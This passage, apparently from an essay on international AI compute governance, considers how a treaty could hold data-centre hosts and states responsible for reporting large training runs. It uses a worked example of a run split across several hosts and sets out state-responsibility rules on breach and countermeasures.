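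This objection is a good reason not to make hosts strictly responsible for the run, but a much weaker reason to expect little of them. If small hosts had lower standards, data centres would probably move to them, as the Seabed Disputes Chamber feared mining companies would. A government can count a tenant's chips, identify the customer, keep the records and let inspectors in without understanding the tenant's code.

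The agreement could therefore hold a host strictly responsible for doing those tasks, but responsible for the run itself only if the host was at fault. A host that had done them all would not be in breach, and a host accused of carelessness would have to show that it had done them, since it holds the evidence. The parent company's home state could fairly accept strict responsibility for the group's total, because it can demand the whole group's records. If small hosts could not afford the monitoring, the home states of the companies that use their data centres could pay for it.

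In the example, suppose C and F had reported their shares promptly and G had reported nothing. A and G would be in breach, but C and F would not, although they had contributed two-thirds of the computation. If all three hosts had reported, only A would be in breach, and the international agency that received the reports would have to explain why it had not added them together. If A had never signed, there might be no state in breach, which is a serious weakness of fault-based rules. The hosts would still have to stop renting chips to the company once they knew about the training run.

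A state found in breach would face consequences even if the model had harmed nobody. Article 30 requires the responsible state to end the violation and, where appropriate, to guarantee that it will not happen again. Because a secret run would undermine the reason for everyone else's restraint, every other party could probably treat itself as injured under article 42. Injured states may respond with countermeasures, such as suspending promised chip supplies. Countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force, and the injured state normally has to call on the responsible state to comply and offer to negotiate first.

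A government that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk. If it cut off G's chip supply over a run that turned out to be 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or that had happened somewhere else, it would itself have broken the agreement. The parties would do better to have an international body decide whether a violation had occurred before anyone suspended supplies. That body would need a short deadline, because a finished model can be copied within hours.
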